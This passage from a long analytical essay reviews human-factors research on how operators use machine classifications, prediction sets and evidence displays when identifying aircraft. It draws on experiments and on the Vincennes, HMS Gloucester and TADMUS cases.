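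People almost never reversed their answers after the robot agreed, so these results can be compared with the aircraft experiment across all trials. Holbrook's participants changed about 30 per cent of their answers in the first experiment and 35 per cent in the second, compared with 23 per cent for Horowitz and Kahn's. This gap is much smaller than a comparison of 67 with 23 suggests. The tasks may explain part of it, because Holbrook's participants could not check the symbol once it had gone and had only their memory of it to compare with the robot's opinion.

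Holbrook and colleagues describe the results as strong overtrust. That is right about the outcome, since following a random adviser cost people accuracy, but the participants may not have been unreasonable. Someone who is right 72 per cent of the time and believes that the robot is right 80 per cent of the time would be sensible to switch when they disagree. If their mistakes are independent, a robot that accurate would be right in 61 per cent of disagreements. The robot did say that it could be wrong, but nobody told participants which answers had been correct. Their only clue was how often it disagreed with them, and few people could notice the difference between the six disagreements in 12 expected on average from a random robot and the four or so expected from an 80 per cent accurate one.

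The participants also showed some judgement. Those who reversed their first answer had been less sure of it (about 49 on a scale of 100) than those who kept theirs (about 66). Participants were less likely to reverse when their first answer was right, and less likely to switch from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian". These experiments are best read as evidence that people will follow an unproven machine when they are unsure and have no way to test it. An operator using a new classifier in the first days of a war could easily be in that position.

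### Cadets, radiologists and moral advice

Work from 2025 and 2026 does not show the same readiness to follow the machine. Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The paper's summary tables show cadets switching in 14 per cent of rounds with advice and the comparison group in 23 per cent. (Its text gives rates about half as high for both groups.)

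The paper reports that cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of the easier rounds with AI advice, compared with 9.0 per cent for the comparison group. The advice was wrong in only about half of these rounds. When it was wrong, the estimated rates from the paper's statistical model were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the comparison group.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that people are more inclined to reject good advice than to follow bad. That figure is hard to accept. They analysed 516 rounds for the cadets, which is close to what 236 people doing five easy rounds each would produce if every round with AI advice counted, including those in which the AI agreed with them. If half of those rounds had correct advice, the cadets would have rejected nearly nine in ten pieces of it.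 More likely, the count includes many cadets who already had the right answer and so had nothing to change.

The lower rate of following wrong advice is more convincing, but its cause is unclear. The researchers suggest that military education and familiarity with AI may have helped. The cadets also got 77 per cent of practice aircraft right, compared with 52 per cent for the other group, so they had better reason to keep their own answers. The difference in following wrong advice remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, so skill is probably not the whole explanation. The two groups also took the test three years apart, and results from cadets who volunteered for a survey in an international relations course may not apply to a crew that has gone nights without sleep.

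The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the comparison group responded almost the same way to both descriptions. This suggests that stated confidence can influence people who take it seriously. The advice was random either way, so this does not show that the influence was useful.

The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, gave the AI too little weight. *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of military decision-making, also found reluctance. Participants who received ethical advice from a robot often doubted that a computer could understand morality, and none described following the advice blindly. But the study relied on people's accounts of their own reasoning, which can be unreliable, as they were for the pilots who remembered cues that were never there. A moral dilemma is also a different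 kind of question from whether an aircraft is friendly, and people may trust a machine with only one of them.

This variation probably depends largely on how skilled people were at the task and how hard the label was to check. People who had little skill and nothing to check the label against tended to accept it, while cadets and radiologists could compare it with their own judgment. A display designer therefore cannot assume that operators will follow a suggested label, or that they will resist it.

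### Anchoring

Participants in both the aircraft and the drone experiments gave their own answer before they saw the machine's. That answer could act as an anchor, a starting point that later judgements tend to stay too close to, and make participants less likely to switch to the machine's. On an ordinary display, an operator usually sees the machine's label first, such as "hostile fighter, 55 per cent", so the label acts as the anchor instead. The published switching rates may therefore underestimate how much a suggested label shapes an operator's judgement, although neither experiment tested this directly. Some designs try to prevent anchoring on the label by showing it only after the operator has answered.

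Anchoring can affect what evidence an operator looks for as well as the final answer. An operator who begins with "hostile fighter" may look for signs of an attack and treat an ambiguous turn as one. If the screen had instead shown "airliner, 30 per cent", which comes from the same set of scores, the same operator might have started by comparing the track with the civil air routes.

A suggested label can keep influencing operators after it is removed. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) describes experiments in which people classified images with help from a biased AI system, then without it. In the third experiment, people who had used the system kept making its characteristic errors, with no sign of improvement from trial to trial. They also showed the bias on evenly balanced images that had no right answer. The researchers suggest that participants had learned a new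 rule for classifying images from the system's mistakes. If operators learn from a classifier in the same way, hiding its label will not make their judgment of the next contact independent of it, and a crew that has worked with a biased system for months may be a poor check on it.

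## Ranked options and prediction sets

With ranked options, the system shows several candidate identities for one object and leaves the choice to the operator. For the example contact, the screen might show "hostile fighter, airliner, friendly aircraft", with or without the scores of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15. If the operator does nothing, the contact stays unidentified and the system does not fire. A list of nominated targets is different because it ranks many objects by priority and usually gives each one a single label.

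A list of possible identities that includes "airliner" shows that option to an operator who might not have thought of it. But the software still determines which identities appear, how many there are and which comes first.

### Fixed lists and prediction sets

The simplest design always shows the same number of labels, such as the three with the highest scores. A contact with scores of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 gets the same three labels in the same order as the example contact, so without the scores the operator cannot tell a clear case from a doubtful one. A prediction set may contain one label for a clear contact and several for an ambiguous one, so its length indicates how uncertain the classification is.

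The usual way to build such a set is conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the 1990s, according to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026). It works with any existing classifier. Suppose a navy wants the list to include the true identity 90 per cent of the time, and has a calibration set of 99 past contacts whose identities it later established.

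1. For each past contact, subtract the probability that the classifier gave to the true identity from 1. A score near 0 means that the classifier was nearly right, and a score near 1 means that it was badly wrong.
2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. In general, for n past contacts and a permitted error rate α, the rank to take is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. For a new contact, subtract the probability of each possible label from 1, and keep every label whose result is at or below the cut-off.

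Suppose the cut-off is 0.72. For the example contact, hostile fighter scores 0.45, airliner 0.70 and friendly aircraft 0.85, so the set is {hostile fighter, airliner}. The clearer contact's set contains only hostile fighter. A navy that wanted 95 per cent coverage would use the 95th smallest score as the cut-off instead. If that were 0.88, the example contact's set would include all three labels.

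The method works because the new contact's true label also has a score. If the new contact is statistically like the past ones, that score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of falling in the first 90, and whenever it does, the true label is on the list.

A low cut-off can leave the list empty. With a cut-off of 0.40, a label needs a probability of at least 0.60, and none of the example contact's labels has that. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, point out that an empty set under this scoring rule typically means a highly ambiguous case, whereas under some other rules it usually means extreme confidence. The display should therefore always explain an empty list to the operator.

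### What the guarantee covers

The 90 per cent is an average over many contacts, so the chance that a particular list contains the right label can be higher or lower. If the scores are accurate, the example contact has an 85 per cent chance of being a hostile fighter or an airliner, and the single label listed for the clearer contact has a 97 per cent chance of being right.

Even specialists blur this distinction. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) states that if a set at 95 per cent confidence contains two diseases, the patient has one of them with 95 per cent probability. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) call it a mistake to apply the guarantee to a particular set. They add that the guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so the coverage from any one of them will differ somewhat from that average. With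 99 past contacts for calibration, the true coverage would typically be within about 3 percentage points of 90 per cent.

Average coverage can also be high when coverage of a rare class is poor. At 90 per cent coverage, 100 lists in 1,000 may omit the true identity. If only 20 of the 1,000 contacts are airliners, the navy could meet its target even if all 20 of their lists omitted "airliner".

A designer can prevent this by computing a separate cut-off for airliners from past airliners alone, but 99 per cent coverage requires at least 99 of them. With fewer, the formula gives an infinite cut-off, and "airliner" appears on every list. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) tests a compromise on plant and animal photographs, adjusting the scores for how common each class is. This improved decisions on the worst-served classes and made them slightly worse on the best-served,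 but the decision-makers were simulated.

The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, meaning the new contact could swap places with any past one without changing the statistics. An enemy can deliberately violate this condition. A pilot who copies an airliner's speed, altitude and transponder code may lower the score for "hostile fighter" enough to remove that label from the list, and a cut-off computed from undisguised aircraft does not protect against this.

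### Experiments with people

For *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as car, bear and chair. Unaided, people were right 76 per cent of the time and the classifier 85 per cent. When the prediction set contained the right label, people did better with shorter sets, except on the easiest pictures.

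*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a list that varies in length is better than a fixed one, using 450 people, 50 in each of nine groups. The three tasks were naming an object that appeared for 0.22 seconds, choosing the emotion in a Reddit comment, and saying what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. For each task, one group had no help, one saw the three most likely labels, and one saw a conformal set, which varies in length. The researchers matched the two kinds of list so that they contained the right answer about equally often, between 92 and 98 per cent of the time.

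People shown conformal sets were more accurate than people shown three-label lists on all three tasks. On the emotion task, their accuracy was 59 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for people shown the lists. People shown conformal sets were not consistently faster.

The advantage was greatest when the set contained only one label, which made it a suggested label. In a follow-up on the emotion task, a less efficient version of the method produced fewer one-label sets, and accuracy fell to 57 per cent. The benefit is therefore likely to be smaller for ambiguous cases such as the example contact. On the emotion task, the classifier's top answer alone was right 67 per cent of the time, so people would have done better if they had always accepted it. People also tended to do worse with sets than without help on kinds of object that the classifier handled badly.

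*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) used a much harder task, with 1,000 possible labels. Each of 600 people labelled 16 photographs, 12 of which the researchers had degraded with effects such as blur, frost or snow. One group had no aid, one saw the top label with its score, one saw the top ten with scores, and one saw a prediction set without scores. Everyone could search for any label.

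Overall accuracy was 41 per cent without an aid and 63, 64 and 66 per cent with the three displays, in that order. The small differences between displays conceal larger ones between types of image. On spoiled images that the classifier found easy, all three displays always contained the right label, yet people scored 90 per cent with one label, 86 per cent with ten and 80 per cent with a set. The results for hard spoiled images were very different:

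| Display | Right label shown (sets averaging 30 labels) | People right | Right label shown (sets averaging 91 labels) | People right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | – | 24% | – | 52% |
| Top label | 0% | 17% | 10% | 41% |
| Top ten | 60% | 36% | 20% | 30% |
| Prediction set | 90% | 45% | 90% | 51% |

People were nearly twice as accurate with sets averaging 30 labels as with no aid. When the sets averaged 91 labels, people did no better than with no aid, although the right answer was nearly always on the list. The shorter displays made people less accurate, because they rarely contained the right answer and people trusted them anyway. Each column covers only ten images, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

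Long sets were also hard to use on uncorrupted images. When these images were difficult, people were right 74 per cent of the time with sets that averaged 8 labels and 53 per cent of the time with sets that averaged about 51. When people who had a set answered wrongly, the set contained the right label 60 per cent of the time.

The guarantee no longer formally applied once the images were degraded, but the sets grew longer and usually still contained the right label about 80 per cent of the time. This is encouraging for conditions such as fog or a damaged sensor, but it provides little reassurance about an enemy who looks for inputs that make the classifier assign high confidence to a wrong label.

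These participants were members of the public. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) cites one study of professionals, in which a tool that suggested possible skin conditions improved doctors' and nurses' diagnoses in one of every 8 to 10 cases.

Some newer work uses the set to decide whom to ask. For the set {hostile fighter, airliner}, Bary's method would send the contact to whichever operator had the best record of telling fighters from airliners, even if a colleague was better overall. Paat and Shen (2025), in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, use the set to choose a group of experts and combine their answers. Both methods did well in tests, but the tests used recorded or simulated human answers. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) acknowledges that conformal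 methods have advanced faster than their practical impact has grown.

### Answers outside the list

A strict system accepts only labels on the list, while a lenient one lets the operator enter something else. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez compared the two by giving some participants an "Other" option, which let them pick any of the remaining categories. People were more accurate without this option at every competitive setting of the list. A strict list guarantees a wrong answer when it omits the true identity, but those who left the list must have abandoned a right answer more often than they found a missing one.

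This average includes people who did worse because of the strict system. Straitouri and colleagues define counterfactual harm as the system causing someone to get an answer wrong that they would have got right alone. They assume that shortening a list never hurts a person as long as the right label stays on it. Under that assumption, harm occurs exactly when the list omits the right label for someone who would have been right alone. In their data, every strict list that could leave out a label caused some harm, and the settings with the highest accuracy caused harm in more than 1 per cent of cases.

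As with Skitka's aid, a gain in average accuracy may not be worthwhile if the list causes errors much more serious than those it corrects. Straitouri and colleagues treat all errors as equally bad and suggest weighting them by severity in future work.

The participants also had only the picture, the same information the classifier had. An air-defence operator may also have a flight plan or a telephone call from a neighbouring unit, and is then more likely than the participants were to be right when choosing a label outside the list. A strict list would prevent the operator from acting on that information. If it contained only "hostile fighter", the operator could not choose any other label.

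A possible compromise is to start from the operator's own candidates. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the person proposes a set of labels, and the software then removes unlikely labels and adds likely ones, with a separate cut-off for each step. For example, it might keep a proposed label with a probability of at least 0.10 but add a new one only at 0.50 or above. If an operator proposed "airliner" and "friendly aircraft" for the example contact, the software would keep both and add "hostile fighter".

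The designer can set one limit on how often the software removes a true label that the person proposed, and another on how often it fails to add one that the person missed. In tests on images, medical text and numerical predictions, the combined sets had better coverage than the person's or the software's own sets, or were smaller, or both. The limits hold only on average, so they do not protect an operator in a particular case.

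### Which candidate comes first

Most lists put the most likely label first, but another label may matter more. Hullman and colleagues give the example of a doctor looking at a photograph of a skin condition. Psoriasis may be more likely than melanoma, but missing a melanoma is so much worse that the doctor may be right to investigate melanoma first.

Ordering by danger is harder in air defence because there are two dangers. The table multiplies each of the example contact's probabilities by the illustrative costs given earlier:

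| Candidate | Probability | Expected cost if the ship holds fire | Expected cost if the ship engages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile fighter | 0.55 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Airliner | 0.30 | 0 | 30 |
| Friendly aircraft | 0.15 | 0 | 3 |

A designer who orders the list by danger has to know which decision the operator faces. An operator worried about being attacked would want "hostile fighter" at the top, where it would also be if the list were ordered by likelihood. An operator about to fire would want "airliner" at the top and "hostile fighter" at the bottom.

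*Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) describes a formal rule for choosing the action whose worst outcome within the prediction set is least bad. For {hostile fighter, airliner}, the worst-case loss is 100 for engaging and 10 for holding fire, so an operator following the rule would hold fire. The rule needs no probabilities, which suits a set shown without scores.

But the rule gives a remote possibility as much weight as a likely one. If a navy demanded such high coverage that "airliner" stayed on the list at 0.02, the rule would still require holding fire on the contact with a 0.97 score for hostile fighter, although engaging it has a much lower expected loss. The rule also depends heavily on what the list leaves out, since without "airliner" it would favour engaging the example contact. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) proposes a less brittle rule,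 which minimises expected loss under the worst distribution that fits the coverage guarantee.

A radar warning receiver picks up the radar signals reaching an aircraft, compares features such as frequency and pulse spacing with a library of known radars, and shows the pilot a symbol for the likely source. Sometimes a signal fits two entries. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that it comes from a harmless surveillance radar and a 20 per cent chance that it comes from one guiding a missile. If the display has room for only one symbol, the pilot sees only the top-ranked candidate, so the ranking determines whether the missile radar is shown.

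The missile radar should come first for a pilot deciding whether to take evasive action. If ignoring a real missile is 100 times as bad as making an unnecessary manoeuvre, the earlier decision rule favours manoeuvring whenever the probability of a missile is above about 1 per cent. A pilot who saw only "surveillance radar" would not manoeuvre, even if the probability of a missile were above that threshold.

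The same symbol could mislead a pilot deciding whether to attack the radar, because the most likely source is harmless and may be friendly. Giving priority to the more dangerous candidate also produces many false alarms. At a 2 per cent chance of a missile radar, manoeuvring is still worthwhile by this arithmetic, but 49 in 50 such warnings would be false, and pilots might start to ignore them. Showing both candidates, with the more likely one marked, would hide neither, but it takes longer to read.

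The experiments with people provide little evidence on how to order the labels, because Cresswell and colleagues did not tell participants which labels were more likely, and Zhang and colleagues always put the most likely label first.

### Default choices, missing candidates and delay

Operators may take the first item on a list, as the captain did with the waypoints before the Cali crash. In Zhang's experiment, 26 people who used prediction sets said they trusted the predictions, and half of them said they concentrated on the top suggestions. The group was small and was describing its own behaviour, but the result suggests that a long list can work much like a single suggested label.

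Operators may also assume that the list is complete. The set for the example contact leaves out a 15 per cent chance that the aircraft is friendly, and the screen does not show this. In Zhang's study, 48 per cent of participants with prediction sets took every answer for the spoiled images from the list, compared with 25 per cent of those with ten labels and 3 per cent of those with one.

The 48 per cent is weak evidence of over-reliance because, if the balanced design gave each person three images from each group of ten, there was about an even chance that all 12 of a person's sets contained the right label. With the ten-label display, everyone would have had at least one image for which the right label was missing, so the quarter who never looked beyond those lists were relying on them too much.

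Long lists also take longer to check. The operator in the earlier missile example had 5 seconds. If checking one candidate takes 2 seconds, the operator can check two but not three, and is likely to guess or fall back on a default when given a list of five. Raising the coverage target worsens this problem because it makes the lists longer. When operators have little time, a designer may do better to show two candidates and state how often neither is correct.

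### "None of these"

Designers could address missing candidates by adding "none of these" to every list. The closest test of this is Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez's experiment, in which an "Other" option lowered accuracy. But every photograph in it belonged to one of the 16 categories, so participants never saw an object that the classifier had no label for. An air-defence operator might see one, and none of the listed labels would then be correct.

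Such objects are rare, so most presses of the button can be wrong even if operators seldom misuse it. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 contacts are of an unfamiliar type, and that operators press "none of these" for half of them and for 3 per cent of the other 990. That makes 5 correct presses and about 30 mistaken ones, so about one press in seven is right.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what the button does. If it enters a new identity or removes the contact from the list of threats, the 30 mistakes could be serious. If it marks the contact "unknown" and starts another transponder challenge or a closer look at the track, most of the mistakes will waste only a few seconds. Showing a list can also make operators less likely to press the button. In Zhang's experiment, 60 per cent of people who saw one label reported searching the full range of labels for a better match, compared with 23 per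 cent of those who saw ten labels and 28 per cent of those who saw a prediction set.

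## Raw data and displays of evidence

A display of raw data or evidence shows what the sensors have measured and leaves the operator to identify the contact. For the example contact, the screen might show its track over the last two minutes, its speed and altitude, and a note that it has not answered a transponder challenge. The display either omits the machine's label or makes it secondary. If the operator does nothing, the contact stays unidentified and the system does not fire.

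Showing only raw data leaves the operator freer to choose an identity than a ranked list does. The operator can consider a fighter, an airliner or something that is in no library, but also has to classify every contact unaided in the same few minutes.

### What "raw" leaves out

No display is completely raw. A radar receiver's gain setting determines how weak an echo can be and still appear. High gain fills the screen with echoes from waves, birds and rain, while low gain may hide a small aircraft. Filters then remove echoes that are not moving, and tracking software joins successive echoes into a single track. A designer also decides whether altitude appears as a number, as a line or not at all. Any of these steps can hide the detail that would have settled the identity, and the operator may be no more likely to notice the loss than when Kerns's system hid tanks as clutter.

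Some systems let the operator choose how much processing to see. *Application of Cognitive Modeling to Tactical Scene Generation* (Sheffer and Vaughan, 1999) describes a submarine workstation on which the operator can start from the software's assessment of a track and "drill down" through each stage of processing to the sensor data. When the operator acknowledges an alert, such as a possible collision, the software brings up the relevant sonar beams and plots, then waits for the operator to continue. Experts write these sequences of steps in advance, so they largely decide what the operator sees first, although operators can change the sequences or write their own.

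Organised evidence is more processed than sensor data, because the display also shows which identity each reading supports. A common measure of support is the weight of evidence, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication of ratios into addition, so an operator can see how much each reading contributes to the total.

Suppose that fighters are 5.5 times as likely as airliners to leave a transponder challenge unanswered, and that airliners are 3 times as likely as fighters to be on a civil air route. If the two are equally common and the readings are independent, the evidence for the example contact looks like this:

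| Reading | Identity it favours | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| No transponder reply | Fighter, 5.5 to 1 | +0.74 |
| On a civil air route | Airliner, 3 to 1 | −0.48 |
| Speed and altitude | Neither | 0 |
| Total | Fighter, 1.83 to 1 | +0.26 |

The total matches the original scores, since 0.55 is 1.83 times 0.30. But unlike "Hostile fighter, 55 per cent", this display shows the operator that the case for a fighter depends entirely on one missing reply. If a neighbouring ship reports that the airliner due on that route has a broken transponder, the first row no longer favours a fighter, and the contact is at least three times as likely to be an airliner as a fighter.

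The weights come from the same kind of performance figures a classifier uses. If the 5.5 is wrong, the evidence display is wrong too, though an operator who knows the local transponders might spot the mistake.

### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system tracked aircraft accurately but left the crew to identify their type. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the ship's recorded data with what the crew remembered.

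The Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian F-14 fighters also used, while Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. About seven minutes passed between the first detection and the decision to fire, and the captain knew about the aircraft for roughly four of them. According to the investigation, the tactical information coordinator began reporting that the aircraft was descending 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire. Three others supported his report, though perhaps not independently. The recordings show that the aircraft was climbing throughout. When the missiles hit, it was passing 13,500 feet on its way to 14,000.

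The coordinator's console would have shown the altitude rising, as would the console of the senior officer who passed his report to the captain. The senior officer did not check his console, later explaining that he "had no reason to doubt" the men who were reporting. The captain heard only other people's conclusions about the data. He did not usually read these figures himself, because he thought his operators were better trained to do so.

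Medical experts who advised the investigation suggested that the cause was "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are convinced of a story misperceive whatever contradicts it. The crew's story probably began when an operator's equipment picked up, once or possibly twice, a military transponder code that Iranian F-14s used. The airliner was sending only a civilian code. The equipment received replies from a set distance, which the operator had to adjust by hand to follow a moving aircraft. He had set it to the distance of the airfield, so the code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground there. The code was genuine sensor data, but the crew attributed it to the wrong aircraft.

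Other ambiguous facts then seemed to fit. The captain thought it suspicious that the aircraft was three or four miles from the centre of its air corridor, although the corridor was 20 miles wide. Airliners left Bandar Abbas more often than F-14s did. The investigation's schedule lists six civilian departure times for that day, while F-14s had flown one patrol a day over the previous eight days. The gunfight made a military flight more likely than usual, but an airliner was still an obvious possibility, and nobody followed up when one officer suggested it.

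The aircraft already had a label when the crew read its altitude. Standing guidance was to mark every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", and an operator then entered the aircraft as an F-14. The crew therefore read the altitude much as they would have with a mistaken suggested label. The case is good evidence that people can overlook accurate data that contradicts a label, but little evidence about how they read data without one. It does not show that a crew with accurate data needs a machine to interpret it.

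Sensor quality was not the problem either. A Pentagon spokesman quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *2 Gulf Ships Reported Jet Not Descending* said that the frigate Sides and the Dubai control tower had both reported that the airliner was not descending. Defence officials stressed that the radar on Vincennes was much more accurate than a frigate's. If so, Vincennes had a less accurate account of the airliner's movements than Sides did, despite having better radar.

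Senior officers disagreed about whether the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the report was unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft was not answering warnings and could still have attacked from that height and distance. If he was right, the captain might well have fired even with a perfect altitude display. The chairman still recommended considering an "ascending" or "descending" mark on the ship's large screen, so that the captain would not have to look for this information on another display.

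### HMS Gloucester

The psychologist Gary Klein describes a case with the opposite outcome in *Sources of Power* (1998). In February 1991, Lieutenant Commander Michael Riley was watching the radar aboard the British destroyer HMS Gloucester, off Kuwait, when a contact appeared near the coast and headed out to sea. Within seconds he was convinced it was an Iraqi Silkworm missile. American A-6 aircraft had been flying back along much the same path, and their radar echoes were about the same size and speed. Altitude would have distinguished a missile from an A-6, but Riley's main radar did not measure it. He had the contact shot down, and it turned out to be a missile.

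Riley could not say how he had known. He thought the contact had accelerated, but the recording showed no acceleration in the time he had to judge it. Klein's explanation is that the radar could not pick out low-flying objects against the land. The missile flew lower than the aircraft did, so it appeared on the radar later and farther from the coast. Riley had watched so many returning aircraft that this looked wrong to him.

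If Klein is right, the crucial evidence was the distance from the coast at which the contact first appeared, which was visible in the radar picture but not in any of the usual measurements. A designer listing evidence for and against a missile would probably not have thought to include it, and a display that showed only a symbol and a speed would have left it out. This is the strongest reason for keeping unprocessed data available even when a good summary exists.

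The case doesn't show that officers should generally act on such feelings. Klein worked out his explanation afterwards, and nobody can now test whether it was what Riley noticed. Also, people tell this story because Riley was right. To judge how far to trust his instinct, we would need to know how often aircraft had alarmed him in the same way. If missiles were rare on that path, most of his alarms could have been false even if aircraft seldom worried him, as with the flags in the earlier 1,000-contact example. Riley may have been much more accurate than that, but we can't tell from one success.

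Officers also differ in skill, and the difference is hard to see from outside. Someone who had joined Gloucester that morning would have had the same picture as Riley but no memory of where the aircraft usually appeared. On Vincennes, a change in the crew's battle organisation had put an inexperienced officer in charge of coordinating air defence. Crist thought this had removed a check on the reports and contributed to the failure. A raw display therefore gives experienced and inexperienced officers the same data, but the inexperienced ones are less able to use it to question a judgement.

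### TADMUS

After the Vincennes incident, the US Navy set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, say that the attack on the frigate Stark also prompted it. Stark's commander had judged an approaching aircraft harmless and held fire, and the aircraft attacked. A better display would therefore need to make operators less likely both to fire on harmless aircraft and to hold fire against hostile ones.

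Part of the difficulty was overload. A crew with full information about a contact would use about twelve variables to judge its identity and intent, few of which are conclusive alone. For example, crews generally do not consider an aircraft above 20,000 feet a threat and are more suspicious of one below 10,000 feet, but many aircraft fly between the two, as the Iran Air flight did. With five contacts, a crew has 60 values to follow, many of which keep changing.

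*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the mistakes that experienced crews made in simulators with their existing displays. The crews confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, forgot what a contact had been doing, and misremembered whether it was climbing or descending. The crew of the Vincennes made an error similar to the last one during a gunfight, and the simulator results suggest that crews can make it without one. The displays gave current values, so a crew member had to remember earlier ones to work out a trend.

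The prototype TADMUS system showed a contact's altitude trend directly. Its track history display plotted altitude against distance from the ship, so a climbing aircraft appeared as a rising line. The display also showed the range of each side's weapons. A later version added an arrow showing whether the altitude was increasing, steady or decreasing.

Another display, called the basis for assessment, listed the evidence for a threat, the evidence against it, and the assumptions needed to conclude that the contact was a threat. For the example contact, the missing transponder reply would be evidence for a threat, and the civil air route would be evidence against it. One assumption would be that the aircraft's transponder was working. Listing that assumption gives the operator something to check, perhaps by calling air traffic control.

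The designers wanted the system to help officers decide without deciding for them. According to Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, officers who tried early versions wanted access to the raw data when deciding whether to engage, and the prototype could show it for any contact. But the system also made its own assessment of whether each contact was a threat, and its evidence display used a fixed set of possible conclusions. An operator who wanted to know whether the example contact was an airliner or a friendly aircraft would have found both grouped under "non-threat".

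Morrison and colleagues tested the prototype with eight expert Navy teams in a simulator. Each team went through four crowded peacekeeping scenarios, two with its usual displays alone and two with the prototype added. At set times, the teams named the contacts they thought most important, and the researchers compared these with the choices of five independent experts. With the prototype, teams identified significantly more of the important contacts early and midway through a scenario. There was no clear difference late in the scenario, perhaps because the important contacts were obvious by then.

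Teams with the prototype were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. They spent less time asking one another for sensor data and needed fewer messages to clarify a contact's speed or altitude. They did better with the prototype even though the officers had far more practice with their old displays.

However, the researchers do not report how often teams engaged friendly or neutral aircraft, which was the mistake the Vincennes crew made. Faster defence against real threats would have helped Stark, but crews could also defend faster simply because a display made them readier to fire. The officers, who were well placed to judge, thought the evidence display would help them avoid mistaken engagements, but that is only their opinion.

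The experiment also cannot show which part of the prototype helped, because the researchers tested all the displays together. One of them, the response manager, listed planned actions and showed when to take each one. It was partly a command display and may account for much of the improvement in defensive action.

The officers spent most of their time on the response manager, the track history and the summary of current data, and less on the display of evidence for and against a threat. This fits an earlier analysis of how such officers assess a situation, which found that 87 per cent of their handling of information involved matching it to familiar patterns and 12 per cent involved building an explanation for something unfamiliar. Officers rated the evidence display as substantially helpful when data conflicted and they had time to read the display. Data on ambiguous contacts conflict by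 definition, but officers often don't have time to read the display.

### Adding evidence to a suggested label

Unlike the TADMUS test, an experiment with fighter pilots compared three versions of a display for classifying objects. The first gave written information about the object, with no automated help. The second added a class suggested by the software. The third also showed the sensor values behind the suggestion, in graphs that compared them with uncertain historical values.

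The pilots made the most correct classifications with the third version, and also trusted it most. They took longer with both automated versions than with the written information alone, and reported a slightly higher workload with the third. Their confidence in their decisions was about the same with all three, so it was a poor indicator of which display was helping them.

These results favour showing the evidence behind a suggested label, at least when the operator has time to read it. No version showed the graphs without the suggested label, so the results do not show that evidence works better alone. The extra time may shrink with practice. The pilots generally expected an automated aid to make them faster after more training with it, but the experiment did not test this.

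### Evaluative AI

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposes making this kind of evidence the main output of a decision aid, an approach he calls "evaluative AI". The person chooses a hypothesis, and the software provides evidence for and against it or compares it with another hypothesis. The software may rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but it does not have to recommend an answer.

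For the example contact, an operator could select "airliner" and see that the civil air route supports it and the missing transponder reply counts against it. The operator could then select "friendly aircraft" and see how the same readings count for or against it. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool that does this for photographs of possible skin cancers, showing the evidence for and against each diagnosis.

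This design gives the operator a good deal of initiative, because the operator starts the inquiry and decides which identities to examine, but it works only if the operator uses that initiative. On Vincennes, such a tool might have helped the officer who suggested that the aircraft was commercial to show his colleagues the climbing track and the civilian code. It would not have helped a crew in which nobody thought to ask about an airliner, unless the software displayed that possibility unprompted.

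Experiments have had mixed results on whether showing people evidence for and against each hypothesis improves their decisions. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, compared this approach with an aid that recommended an answer and with one that gave only an explanation. People shown this evidence made more accurate decisions than either of the other groups and relied on the software less. They were slightly more likely than those given recommendations to reject the software's help when it would have been useful.

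*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no improvement in decisions when people received evidence from the AI. They took longer, although their mental workload was no higher, and many looked at the evidence only superficially. The researchers also saw signs of automation bias. Listing evidence for both sides evidently does not ensure that people weigh it, and someone in a hurry can take the side with the longer list as the answer.

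The two experiments used different systems, so their results may differ because one system presented its evidence more clearly. Neither result carries over directly to air defence. The paper that found no benefit calls for tests in specialist fields and better simulations of high-stakes decisions.

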